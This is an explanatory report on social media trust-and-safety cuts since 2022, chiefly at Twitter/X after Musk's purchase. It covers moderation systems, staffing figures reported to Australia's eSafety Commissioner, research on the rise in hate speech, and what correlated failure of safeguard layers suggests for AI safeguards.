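# Trust-and-safety cuts at social media platforms since 2022 and what they suggest about AI safeguards

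## What trust-and-safety teams did before the cuts

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for the staff, rules and tools that online companies use to limit abuse of their services, such as spam, fraud, harassment, hate speech, terrorist propaganda and images of child sexual abuse. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the phrase to at least 1999 and the auction site eBay. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work (Citron and Waldman, *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, 2026).

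The trend reversed after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its workforce in half. Other large technology companies shrank their safety staff in the following years. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and greatly reduce automated detection.

These events matter for AI because AI developers also protect their products with several safeguards that a single company pays for and controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails the others still work. The platforms have unintentionally tested how independent such layers can be when one company owns them all.

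### One post and the people who handled it

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report, found that Facebook was more open about its moderation process than YouTube or Twitter, so Facebook's system around 2022 is the easiest to follow. In a hypothetical case, a user posts a photograph of a street market with a caption that calls the stallholders, who belong to an ethnic minority, vermin.

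Written rules determined whether a post could stay up. Facebook's content policy team wrote the company's rules, the Community Standards, which prohibited hateful attacks on people for characteristics such as race and ethnicity. *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018) described a team spread over 11 offices that included a human rights lawyer and a former rape crisis counsellor and was run by Bickert, a former criminal prosecutor. To change a rule, the team first raised the problem at a regular internal meeting, then gathered data and opinions from inside and outside the company and returned with a recommendation for discussion, according to Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018). The wording had to be concrete enough for thousands of people without legal training to apply it in the same way.

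Once the post is up, a program called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a rule. Facebook's engineers built its classifiers in two stages, according to Meta (2022). Artificial intelligence teams made general models that could recognise what is in a photo or interpret text, and "integrity" teams turned these into narrower models that predicted, for example, hate speech. Depending on the prediction, separate software then deleted the post, showed it to fewer people or sent it to a human reviewer.

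That decision depends on a threshold, the classifier score above which the company acts on the content. In an example from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, scores run from 0 to 1, and software removes anything above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. Raising the threshold spares more innocent posts but lets more abuse through. Facebook set a high threshold for removing hate speech automatically. Rosen (2021) explains in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that hate speech looks much like posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech they have suffered, and a lower threshold would remove those posts too.

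The market post might score 0.9, since "vermin" could mean rats between the stalls, so it joins the queue. Posts that users report also go there. King and Gotimer (2020) wrote in *How We Review Content* that software ranked the queue by how fast a post was spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely it was to break a rule. They added that reviewers would be less likely to reach low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing.

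The person who opens the market post most likely works for a contractor. By Meta's count in January 2022, partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers, who worked at more than 20 sites and in more than 50 languages. Full-time Meta employees also reviewed content as part of wider jobs. Blackwell describes the usual contract job as reviewing hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, for low wages and under complex rules that change frequently. A reviewer who could not decide on the caption could pass it to specialists on Meta's own operations or policy teams. The company audited reviewers' accuracy every week, but Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded in 2018 that they were wrong in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that if they reviewed three million posts a day, they made 300,000 mistakes daily.

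Facebook treated posts by celebrities and other prominent users differently. Under a programme called cross-check, it left up the posts of listed politicians, media organisations and business partners while more senior staff reviewed them again. A post could go through up to five rounds of review, and the later rounds involved the legal and communications departments and sometimes the company's global leadership. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* reported that decisions took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States, well after most of a post's audience would have seen it.

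Ordinary users can appeal the removal of a post. Facebook introduced appeals for individual posts in 2018, starting with those removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. Bickert promised that a person would review every appeal, typically within 24 hours.

After an appeal, a small number of disputed cases could go to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Facebook established and funded in 2020. The Board overturned four of five removals in its first decisions, as Fortune (2021) reported, which suggests that it was willing to overrule the company. Other outsiders checked Facebook's moderation statistics rather than individual posts. An advisory group assessed whether the company's metrics were meaningful, and Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company gave the group confidential details of its methods. The accounting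 firm EY later examined the calculations and found them fairly stated, according to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022). For false rather than hateful claims, Facebook relied on independent fact-checking organisations, whose verdicts usually led to a label and a smaller audience and seldom to removal.

### How the teams grew

Around 2009 Facebook had some 100 million users, 12 moderators and one page of rules. Dave Willner, one of the moderators, told Barrett that their job was "to delete things like Hitler and naked people". He later wrote the 15,000-word document on which the Community Standards are based. By 2010 the in-house team could no longer handle the volume of complaints, so Facebook turned to contractors, who were cheaper and quick to hire. It had about 1,000 moderators in 2013, 4,500 in 2016 and 15,000 in 2020. By then Google had about 10,000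 people checking YouTube and its other products, and Twitter, a far smaller company, had about 1,500.

Embarrassment drove much of this. In 2013 Facebook defended pages of jokes about rape, then reversed itself after feminists protested and large corporations threatened to withdraw their advertising. In 2015 Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, admitted in a leaked memo that the company had "sucked" at handling abuse for years. Russian operatives used Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to spread disinformation around the 2016 US election. In 2017 Facebook took more than two hours to remove a video of a murder in Cleveland, and about a day to remove one of a man in Thailand killing his baby daughter. Zuckerberg then announced that the company would add 3,000 moderators. The information scholar Sarah Roberts told Barrett that moderation was "the ultimate brand-protection scheme", aimed at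 both users and advertisers.

Legal pressure was weaker, at least in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Europe was stricter. A German law of 2017 required platforms to delete obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a report, and the European Union was preparing its Digital Services Act. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* notes that many companies set up their teams partly to comply with legislation, which is why some teams still sit close to the legal department.

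A profession formed around trust-and-safety work. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) launched in 2020, an academic journal followed in 2021, and TSPA held the first TrustCon, a conference for the field, in 2022.

Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) reported 40,000 people working on safety and security and more than $13 billion spent since 2016. The 40,000 included outside contractors, as Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016* pointed out, and "security" covers a good deal besides moderation. A leaflet from Facebook (2021) compares the 40,000 with 10,000 in 2016, yet Fortune (2018) gave 10,000 as the number in April 2018, well into the hiring drive. Either the total had not changed in two years while the number of moderators rose, or Facebook had changed what it counted. The teams clearly grew a great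 deal, but the fourfold increase comes from Facebook's own figures.

### What the companies measured

Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that the company caught. If a site has 1,000 rule-breaking posts and its moderators remove 500 posts, 450 of which broke a rule, precision is 90% and recall is 45%. The other 50 removals are over-enforcement, the removal or restriction of content that broke no rule.

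Recall is the harder of the two to know because it requires an estimate of everything the company failed to find. Facebook instead advertised its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its own systems found before any user reported it. When Facebook first published figures on hate speech, that share was 23.6%. By 2021, Rosen wrote, it was over 97%.

The proactive rate leaves out whatever the company misses, as Rosen himself acknowledged. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* recounts that Facebook's own researchers estimated the company acted on only about 3 to 5% of hate speech. The estimate appeared in internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen made public, and it is compatible with a high proactive rate. If users post 1,000 hateful items and the company removes 40, of which its software found 39 first, the proactive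 rate is 97.5%, while recall, the share of all hateful items that the company removes, is 4%.

He preferred prevalence, the estimated share of content views that were views of rule-breaking content. Meta's staff estimate it by labeling a sample of views from across the service. For hate speech on Facebook in 2021, prevalence was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, down by almost half in nine months. Its advantage over a count of removals is that it reflects both posts that moderators miss and views that posts receive before moderators remove them. Facebook (2019) observed that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to turn up in the sample than a post with one.

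A weakness of this measure is that the labellers apply Meta's own rules, according to Meta's *Prevalence*. If the company narrows a rule, measured prevalence can fall while users still see the same posts. The measure also excludes private messages. Small percentages can still mean large totals. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily.

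### Why the layers are stacked, and what defeats the stacking

Each of these protections fails often, but the system is tolerable because one may catch a post that another misses. Protections that overlap in this way are called safeguard layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely, the chance that something gets past all of them is the product of their separate miss rates.

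A hypothetical platform has three such layers: a classifier, a team of reviewers who answer user reports, and an outside group that searches for whatever the first two missed. Each layer misses 10% of the harmful posts that reach it. Out of a million harmful posts, the classifier misses 100,000, the reviewers miss 10,000 of those, and the outside group misses 1,000 of those, so 0.1% get through all three.

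If one layer deteriorates, so that the reviewers miss 30%, the total rises to 0.3%, or 3,000 posts. That is three times the original but still a small number, because the other two layers are as good as before. If a single budget cut instead worsens all three layers to 30%, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is 2.7%, or 27,000 posts. Because the miss rates multiply, that is 27 times the original, although no layer has become more than three times worse.

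The budget cut in this example is a common cause, a single event or pressure that weakens several safeguard layers at once. Nuclear engineers have worried about common causes for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that they can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and named the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example.

The example overstates the protection because it assumes that the layers still miss different posts, and real layers are never fully independent. Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion. If the ten always fail in the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

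The layers of moderation on a platform overlap. Classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, so they repeat mistakes that reviewers make consistently. Reviewers also check the classifiers, and abusers keep changing their language and methods, so a company that loses reviewers will eventually have worse classifiers. In one Oversight Board case, Meta's systems automatically removed a cartoon that broke no rule because someone had wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden images.

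In the spring of 2020, the pandemic reduced human review, increased reliance on automated classifiers and made their mistakes harder to correct, all at once. With contract reviewers sent home, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter used more automation and warned that it would make more mistakes. Facebook's filter against profiteering, for example, flagged volunteers who were sewing masks for doctors and nurses. Users might have had such errors corrected on appeal, but appeals also needed reviewers, and according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, from early 2020 the company could not always offer them.

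The companies did not choose to lose reviewers to a virus, and they wanted them back. A platform's budget, leadership and politics, however, always affect all of its safety layers. The same executives approve the rules, pay the engineers, sign the contracts with the reviewing firms and decide how much outsiders may see. Dung and Mai list low willingness to accept a "safety tax", their term for the money or performance given up for safety, among the general ways AI safety techniques can fail together. The same unwillingness can affect all of a platform's layers.

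While its trust-and-safety teams were still near full size, Meta preferred to leave up a rule-breaking post from an account on its cross-check list than to wrongly remove a post that followed the rules. It told the Oversight Board about this preference and cited "the perception of censorship". The Board concluded that cross-check served business concerns more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had used to justify it. The Board was the layer of oversight furthest from Meta's control, but it still depended on the company for funding and information. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions about cross-check.

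## The cuts at Twitter, October 2022 to mid-2023

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed its directors and top executives. The next day he tweeted that Twitter would form a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and would make no major content decisions and restore no banned accounts until the council met. According to *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022), he later changed his mind about the council. Twitter made major content decisions and restored banned accounts without it.

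### The sequence

On 4 November Twitter laid off about 3,700 people, half of its workforce. Yoel Roth, its head of safety and integrity, tweeted that only 15% of the trust-and-safety staff had been laid off. Dang (2022), in *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition*, described the tweet as meant to reassure users and advertisers. Musk called the company's commitment to moderation "absolutely unchanged" (Michigan Public, *Twitter layoffs begin, sparking a lawsuit and backlash*, 2022). Roth resigned within ten days, as did senior staff responsible for privacy, cybersecurity and regulatory compliance.

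Twitter began dismissing contractors on Saturday 12 November. Melissa Ingle, a data scientist who wrote algorithms to find political misinformation in countries including Brazil and Japan, found she could not open her work email. Two hours later, the contracting firm told her she had lost her job, according to *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022). Twitter did not announce how many contractors it had dismissed. Sarah Roberts, an information scholar, put the number at more than 3,000, while Fortune (2022) cited an estimate by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer that about 4,400 of 5,500 contractors had lost their jobs. Musk also gave the remaining employees an ultimatum to work long hours, and hundreds more left.

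Twitter also changed its rules that month. On 18 November Musk announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", under which Twitter would leave some hateful tweets up but show them to fewer people and run no advertisements beside them. On 23 November Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against misleading information about COVID-19. Musk proposed a general amnesty for suspended accounts that day and announced it the next, according to the timeline in Digital Planet's *Hate Speech on Elon Musk’s Twitter*, from Tufts University. The amnesty excluded accounts that had broken the law or engaged in "egregious spam".

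Twitter already had an advisory body, the Trust and Safety Council, formed in 2016. Its members, about 100 outside organisations, gave unpaid advice on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and other problems. Three members resigned on 8 December, saying users' safety was declining. Musk then amplified accusations that they and Twitter's former leaders had done too little about child sexual exploitation, and the three became targets of online attacks.

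On 12 December Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council by email. The email arrived less than an hour before the council's first scheduled meeting under the new ownership, according to sixteen former members in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). The email promised that Twitter would instead consult partners in "bilateral or small group meetings", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ deeply concerned by dissolution of Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022).

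In the next round, on 6 January 2023, Twitter cut at least a dozen people in Dublin and Singapore. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that they included the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and staff who worked on misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, who had succeeded Roth, confirmed some cuts but disputed which areas they affected. She said Twitter had merged teams, dropped roles with too little work and added staff to handle appeals. By then, about 5,000 of the company's 7,500 employees had left.

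### Money and free speech

Musk had financed the purchase partly with almost $13 billion of debt, which cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest. He said that Twitter was losing $4 million a day in early November and might go bankrupt. That rate comes to $1.46 billion a year, close to the interest bill, so the debt could account for the loss.

Twitter's revenue, almost all of it from advertising, was also falling. In the days around the layoffs, more than 40 civil rights and civil society groups urged its 20 largest advertisers to suspend their spending. The Washington Examiner reported that General Motors, General Mills, Pfizer and Audi had stopped advertising. Musk said content moderation had not changed, blamed activists for a "massive drop in revenue" and accused them of trying to "destroy free speech in America". Axios' *Twitter suffers "massive drop in revenue," Elon Musk says* (2022)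 noted that advertisers had other reasons to pull back. In November 2022 the layoffs gave advertisers a new reason for concern, and Musk had more reason to cut costs as advertising revenue fell.

Debt and lost revenue are enough to explain large layoffs, but not the amnesty, which saved no money and risked putting off more advertisers. Disbanding a council of volunteers can also have saved very little. A free-speech motive better explains the amnesty and the softer rules, which Musk had presented as part of a change in what Twitter should allow. He had the power to make that change while he was cutting the payroll.

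Irwin gave a third reason, that the old system had worked badly. In her first interview, in Arab News' *Twitter exec says moving fast on moderation, as harmful content surges* (2022), she said Twitter had relied too much on slow, labour-intensive human review and that Musk wanted more automation. She said he had told her team to worry less about growth and revenue, and that he called safety the top priority every day. Former employees said some of the changes she described had been in preparation since the previous year. Before Musk bought Twitter, for instance, it had already been reducing the reach of some tweets instead of deleting them.

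### Who left

The most detailed staffing figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which can legally require platforms to answer questions. Its first request to Twitter, in February 2023, concerned child sexual abuse. The regulator's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) reports that Twitter left some answers blank, including the number of engineers who worked on safety.

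In June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner sent a second notice, this one about hate speech, to X Corp., the company into which Musk had merged Twitter. The Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the numbers X Corp. supplied.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
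| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The cuts behind the 30% fall in the total were uneven. The number of contract moderators, who make most of the daily decisions about individual posts, fell by about an eighth, while the number of safety engineers, who build and repair the tools that find those posts, fell by four-fifths. Twitter as a whole had lost two-thirds of its employees by January 2023, a somewhat smaller share than among safety engineers, though the engineers' figure includes departures up to May.

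Twitter lost nearly four in five of its public policy staff, who deal with governments and outside organisations. In Australia, it went from three such employees to none and also lost its only trust-and-safety worker.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Newton's estimate. If Twitter had cut 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors in November 2022, only 1,100 would have been left, yet X Corp. counted 2,305 contract moderators alone the following May. Perhaps the 5,500 excluded people who worked for outside reviewing firms, or Twitter hired moderators back. As Roberts pointed out at the time, contractors also did many jobs other than moderation, including Ingle's. Reports that Twitter fired 80% of its contractors therefore don't establish that it fired 80% of its moderators.

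Twitter's early statements match the later figures better for moderators than for engineers. Roth said in November that the layoffs affected front-line moderation staff least, which the later figures support. After the January cuts, Irwin told Reuters that Twitter had "thousands of people" in content moderation and had not cut the teams who did that work daily, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* (2023). X Corp.'s figures show 2,356 moderators in May, which is consistent with "thousands", but they also show that over the whole period Twitter lost 308 contract moderators and more than half of the moderators it employed directly. Irwin may have been talking only about the January round, for which X Corp. gave no separate numbers.

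Her account of the engineers is less well supported. In December 2022 she said that layoffs had not significantly affected the "Health" divisions, Twitter's name for its safety teams. Two people familiar with the cuts told Reuters that more than half of the Health engineers had gone. The fall from 279 safety engineers to 55 supports the two sources, unless most of the departures came after December.

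eSafety published X Corp.'s figures without verifying them, and it found that several of the company's answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant when the deadline passed. For the Asia-Pacific region, X Corp. reported 111 trust-and-safety staff in October 2022, including contractors, but also 2,014 contract moderators, so the regional total evidently leaves the moderators out. If the worldwide total does the same, the 30% fall doesn't cover contract moderators, though its label implies that it does. The separate rows for engineers, moderators and policy staff do not depend on that total, so they are safer evidence.

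### How the layers weakened together

Twitter was relying more on its software just as it lost most of the engineers who maintained it. Irwin said in December 2022 that the company was leaning heavily on automation and had dropped some manual reviews. Automated systems need people to correct them, and Ingle warned in DW Akademie's *Twitter's sacking of content moderators raises concerns* that Twitter's systems could become increasingly unreliable without human oversight.

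The only before-and-after figure for automated detection concerns child sexual abuse material. Twitter told the eSafety Commissioner that between January and October 2022 it found 90% of the material it acted on before anyone reported it, and that this share fell to 75% in the three months after the sale. The rate excludes material that nobody found, and it can fall because users report more as well as because software detects less. Twitter replied that it had improved its methods and by November 2022 was detecting more material itself than users reported, which would be true at any rate above 50%, including 75%. It later told eSafety that the rate had risen again in 2023.

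Child safety was also the area where Twitter had the best case that it was doing more. Irwin said the number of people working on it had not changed. Twitter had begun to automatically take down tweets flagged by people with a record of accurate reports, which she said the previous management had discussed but delayed. Carolina Christofoletti, a researcher who specialises in child sexual abuse material, saw some of it disappear within 30 seconds of reporting it. Irwin also said Twitter had removed about 44,000 accounts in an operation with a cybersecurity group. However, Tech Policy Press' *What’s Going on With Twitter’s Trust & Safety Policy?* cited a report that only one person remained on the team enforcing the ban on this material across the Asia-Pacific region. Both kinds of evidence could be right if the new measures sped up the response to trusted reports while Twitter's own searches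 found a smaller share of the material.

Human review slowed down after the sale. Twitter's median time to respond to a report of a hateful tweet rose from 10 hours to 12, and for direct messages it rose from 16 hours to 28. The cut in moderators is an obvious cause, but those who remained also had more reports to review, at least in Australia. Users there filed about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct between January and 27 October 2022, and about 830,000 in the shorter period from then until the end of May 2023. The daily average rose 23%, from roughly 3,100 to 3,800.

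The delay mattered more for direct messages because Twitter had no automated tools to detect hate in them. The company could learn of an abusive message only if the victim reported it, so no other safeguard could compensate when responses to reports slowed by 75%. In the 16 months the notice covered, Twitter identified 18 hateful direct messages, all from user reports.

The amnesty added to the work of the remaining staff. According to media reports, Twitter restored 62,000 accounts worldwide, 75 of which had more than a million followers. X Corp. told eSafety that Twitter had restored 6,103 accounts, a figure eSafety took to cover Australia only. Twitter had suspended 194 of them, about 3%, for hateful conduct.

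X Corp. said that it had assessed the risk of every reinstated account, but it placed none of them under additional scrutiny afterwards, such as suspending them after fewer new violations than other users. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* that bringing back banned users while cutting safety staff created "a bit of a perfect storm". The next section covers whether hate speech on the platform increased.

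Twitter's rules became less predictable as well as more permissive. In a New York Times article about his resignation, Roth wrote that a company whose owner sets policy by edict "has little need for a trust and safety function". Musk sometimes polled his followers before changing how Twitter moderated content. Patricia Cartes, who had set up the Trust and Safety Council while working at Twitter, contrasted this with the council, which was meant to let experts around the world warn the company how a new policy or product might affect their communities.

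The council could only advise Twitter. It did not review disputes over particular posts, and its former members stressed that it had no say in how much Twitter invested in safety. Cartes's claim that without it there were "no more checks and balances" is therefore too strong. Its abolition did remove a regular source of outside warnings, and X Corp. confirmed to the eSafety Commissioner that it had set up no other advisory body in its place. Twitter had also consulted many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander organisations in Australia, but after it lost its staff there, it had no formal engagement with any of them up to May 2023.

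The reduced-reach policy was meant to make up for some of the lost enforcement. X Corp. said in July 2023 that it had labeled more than 700,000 posts that broke its hateful conduct rules, and that these posts reached 81% fewer people than "healthy" ones. More than a third of the users deleted their posts after Twitter told them about the restriction, and only 4% appealed. If the figures are accurate, labels substantially limited the reach of the hateful posts Twitter found. The figures do not measure how many hateful posts went unlabeled, and Twitter depended on the same reduced engineering staff to find them.

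### What stayed much the same

Twitter upheld about 7,400 of the Australian hate reports from before the sale, or 0.86%, and about 6,200 of those from after it, or 0.75%. eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company had treated them. If moderators had suddenly become far more lenient, the rate would probably have dropped more. But the rate also depends on what users choose to report, and if the reported tweets had become more hateful, it could have stayed steady even under a more lenient standard. The rate was already below 1% under the previous management, so either most of the reports were unfounded or Twitter had long had a very high threshold for upholding them.

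eSafety found several other weaknesses that cannot be attributed to the cuts without more evidence. Twitter had nobody working exclusively on hateful conduct in either October 2022 or May 2023, and left the subject to a broader team. It also lacked tools designed to detect mass attacks on one person, did not block links to websites dedicated to harmful content, and did not test whether its recommendation software amplified hate. X Corp. did not say how these last three compared with the period before the sale.

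Outsiders soon had less information for such comparisons. In 2023 Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data, and in April it said it would stop publishing its twice-yearly transparency reports with enforcement figures, according to iTnews' *Twitter defends its handling of disinformation in Australia*. It still released worldwide takedown totals for 2022 but no longer broke them down by country.

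## What researchers measured on Twitter/X after the cuts

Several research groups counted hateful posts on Twitter before and after Musk bought it, and all found an increase. The longest count, by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) in *X under Musk's leadership*, runs from January 2022 to 9 June 2023 and covers Musk's whole time as chief executive. It is the most useful for judging the effect of the cuts because the researchers also measured ordinary activity on the platform.

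### The longest count

Hickey and colleagues collected English-language posts containing any slur from a list during five random five-minute periods each day. People also use slurs to condemn them or to describe themselves, so the researchers ran the posts through Perspective, a Google classifier. They kept posts that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity and dropped those that scored above 0.3 for sexual content, which left about 3,000. To check the filter, they read 100 random posts from before filtering and 100 from after, and found that the number of clearly harmful posts rose from 44 to 91.

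Hateful posts could increase just because people were posting more overall, so the researchers also sampled posts containing common words such as "thing" and "tell". They scaled both samples up to weekly totals.

| Estimated weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
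| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

Hate posts rose 49% while other activity rose 8%, so hate posts became about 38% more common relative to other activity (1.49 / 1.08 = 1.38). That is a better measure of how the platform changed than the 50% in the paper's abstract.

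The weekly totals are estimates from small samples. The researchers collected posts from 25 minutes of each day, or 1.7% of it, so the estimate of 2,179 hate posts a week is based on about 38 collected posts, and the estimate of 3,246 on about 56. Over 17 months, that is enough data to make chance a very unlikely explanation for the overall rise. The samples included only about two transphobic posts a week before the sale and seven after, so the increase is clear but the 263% figure is rough. The increase in homophobic posts is the least certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers ignored reposts and replaced the toxicity filter with one for attacks on identity groups.

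The slur list also catches only the most blatant hate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, the month before the sale. They estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages, compared with Hickey's count of 2,179 a week in English. A slur count can still track change if open slurs make up a steady share of all hate, but that share may have changed. Extremists often write in code on platforms that restrict hate speech. If some of them switched to open slurs after the sale, the count would rise even if the amount of hate did not.

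Hickey and colleagues used likes as a stand-in for views because they could not see view counts for 2022. In 2023, when they had both, posts with more likes tended to have more views, with a correlation of 0.61. The paper is inconsistent about how likes changed. Its abstract describes a doubling of likes on hate posts, but its figures give a 70% rise. For ordinary posts, the rise is 4% in the introduction, 24% in the results, and 32% when calculated from the paper's totals. Based on those totals, likes on hate posts rose about 29% relative to likes on other posts, a much smaller difference than 70% against 4%.

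Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". The researchers looked for accounts that seemed coordinated because they posted the same string of hashtags, shared the same posts or were active at the same times. Each of these three tests picked out roughly 4,000 accounts, and posting volume did not change significantly in any of the groups after the sale. The paper's discussion nevertheless states that coordinated activity grew more than other activity. A program that estimates how bot-like an account is gave higher scores to 100 random accounts from after the sale than to 100 from before it, but the difference was no longer significant when the sample favoured accounts that post a lot. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often come from spammers, had been declining but began to climb. The study contradicts Musk's claim that there were fewer bots, but it is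 only weak evidence that there were more.

There is much less research on the period after June 2023, by which time Twitter had ended researchers' free access to its data. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026), a study of how people disclosed mental health problems on Twitter around the sale, cites Hickey's two papers in its review of earlier work on hate speech and inauthentic accounts. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) chose the period before the sale because outsiders could still collect data on a large scale then.

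### Earlier counts

The first figures came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, within two weeks of the sale. It found more than 26,000 uses of a slur against Black people in one week, three times the average for 2022 (Fortune, 2022). Use of a slur against trans people was up 53%, and use of one against gay men was up 39%. The group's later counts include every mention of a word, according to Social Media Today. Such counts may overstate hate speech, since fewer than half of the unfiltered posts with a slur were clearly harmful in Hickey's manual check.

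*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) found that hate speech roughly doubled. It used nearly the same method as the later study but stopped at the end of 2022. The researchers give two reasons for the later study's lower figure. They dropped an insult about intellectual disability, which users often used against people without attacking any identity group, and hate speech was already higher in the weeks just before the sale.

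Miller, Weir and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition*, found a similar jump. Working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, and the technology firm CASM, they collected more than a million tweets containing any of 119 words and phrases related to antisemitism and classified them with a combination of 22 hate speech algorithms. They counted a tweet as "plausibly antisemitic" if at least one reasonable reading of it was antisemitic. The average number of these tweets rose from 6,204 a week between June and 26 October 2022 to 12,762 a week up to 9 February 2023. Miller, the report's lead author, estimated in *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over* (2023) that the system was right about 75% of the time.

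Miller also acknowledged that the count missed tweets taken down before the team collected its data in early December. That omission probably exaggerates the rise, because a tweet from June had had six months to disappear and one from late November only days. Tonneau and colleagues found that a fifth of hateful tweets were gone after five months. In the extreme case, with a fifth of the earlier tweets missing and none of the later ones, the true increase would be about 64% instead of 106%. Tonneau and colleagues also found that hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets. Deletions therefore affect Hickey's 38% much less, because both sides of that comparison lose about the same share.

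ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) reports one finding in Twitter's favour. Of the antisemitic tweets posted after the sale, 12% later became unavailable, compared with 6% of those posted before it, and the report suggests that Twitter may have been removing more. This is weak evidence, because the earlier tweets in the collection had already stayed up through the weeks when Twitter was most likely to remove them.

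### What caused the increase

Timing is the main obstacle to blaming the cuts for the rise in hate speech. In Hickey's weekly figures, hate speech began to rise just before 27 October, when Musk had not yet dismissed anyone, so the cuts cannot have started the rise, although they may have prolonged it. Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any particular policy.

Some users may have acted because they expected Musk to loosen moderation, as he had promised. In early October he proposed to complete the purchase. Jikeli and Soemer's *Conversations About Jews on Twitter* describes a campaign around that time by users of the message board 4chan to spread racist and antisemitic propaganda on Twitter. Twitter's safety chief blamed the first surge on a "focused, short-term trolling campaign". Such a campaign could plausibly explain a few days of higher counts, but not more than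 six months of them.

A 2023 study by Hickey and colleagues gives some direct evidence that existing users changed their behaviour. It followed 195 accounts that had posted hate in October or November 2022. The proportion of hate in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale, and later peaks were still above October's highest level. Because of how the accounts were chosen, the result can't be extended to other users. Daily counts from a larger panel would help to separate the effect of users' expectations from the effect of lost staff. Hate should jump with Musk's announcements if expectations were the cause, and climb again after the November dismissals if lost staff were, especially in kinds of abuse that only a human reviewer can judge.

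The mix of users was also changing. In the first days after the sale, people or bots opened 3,855 accounts that later posted at least one antisemitic tweet, more than triple the earlier rate, according to ISD. These accounts made up under 3% of the 146,516 that posted such tweets during the study, so they cannot explain much of the doubling. Other users left for rival services such as Mastodon. Departures can raise the share of posts that are hateful, but not the number, which is what Hickey and ISD counted.

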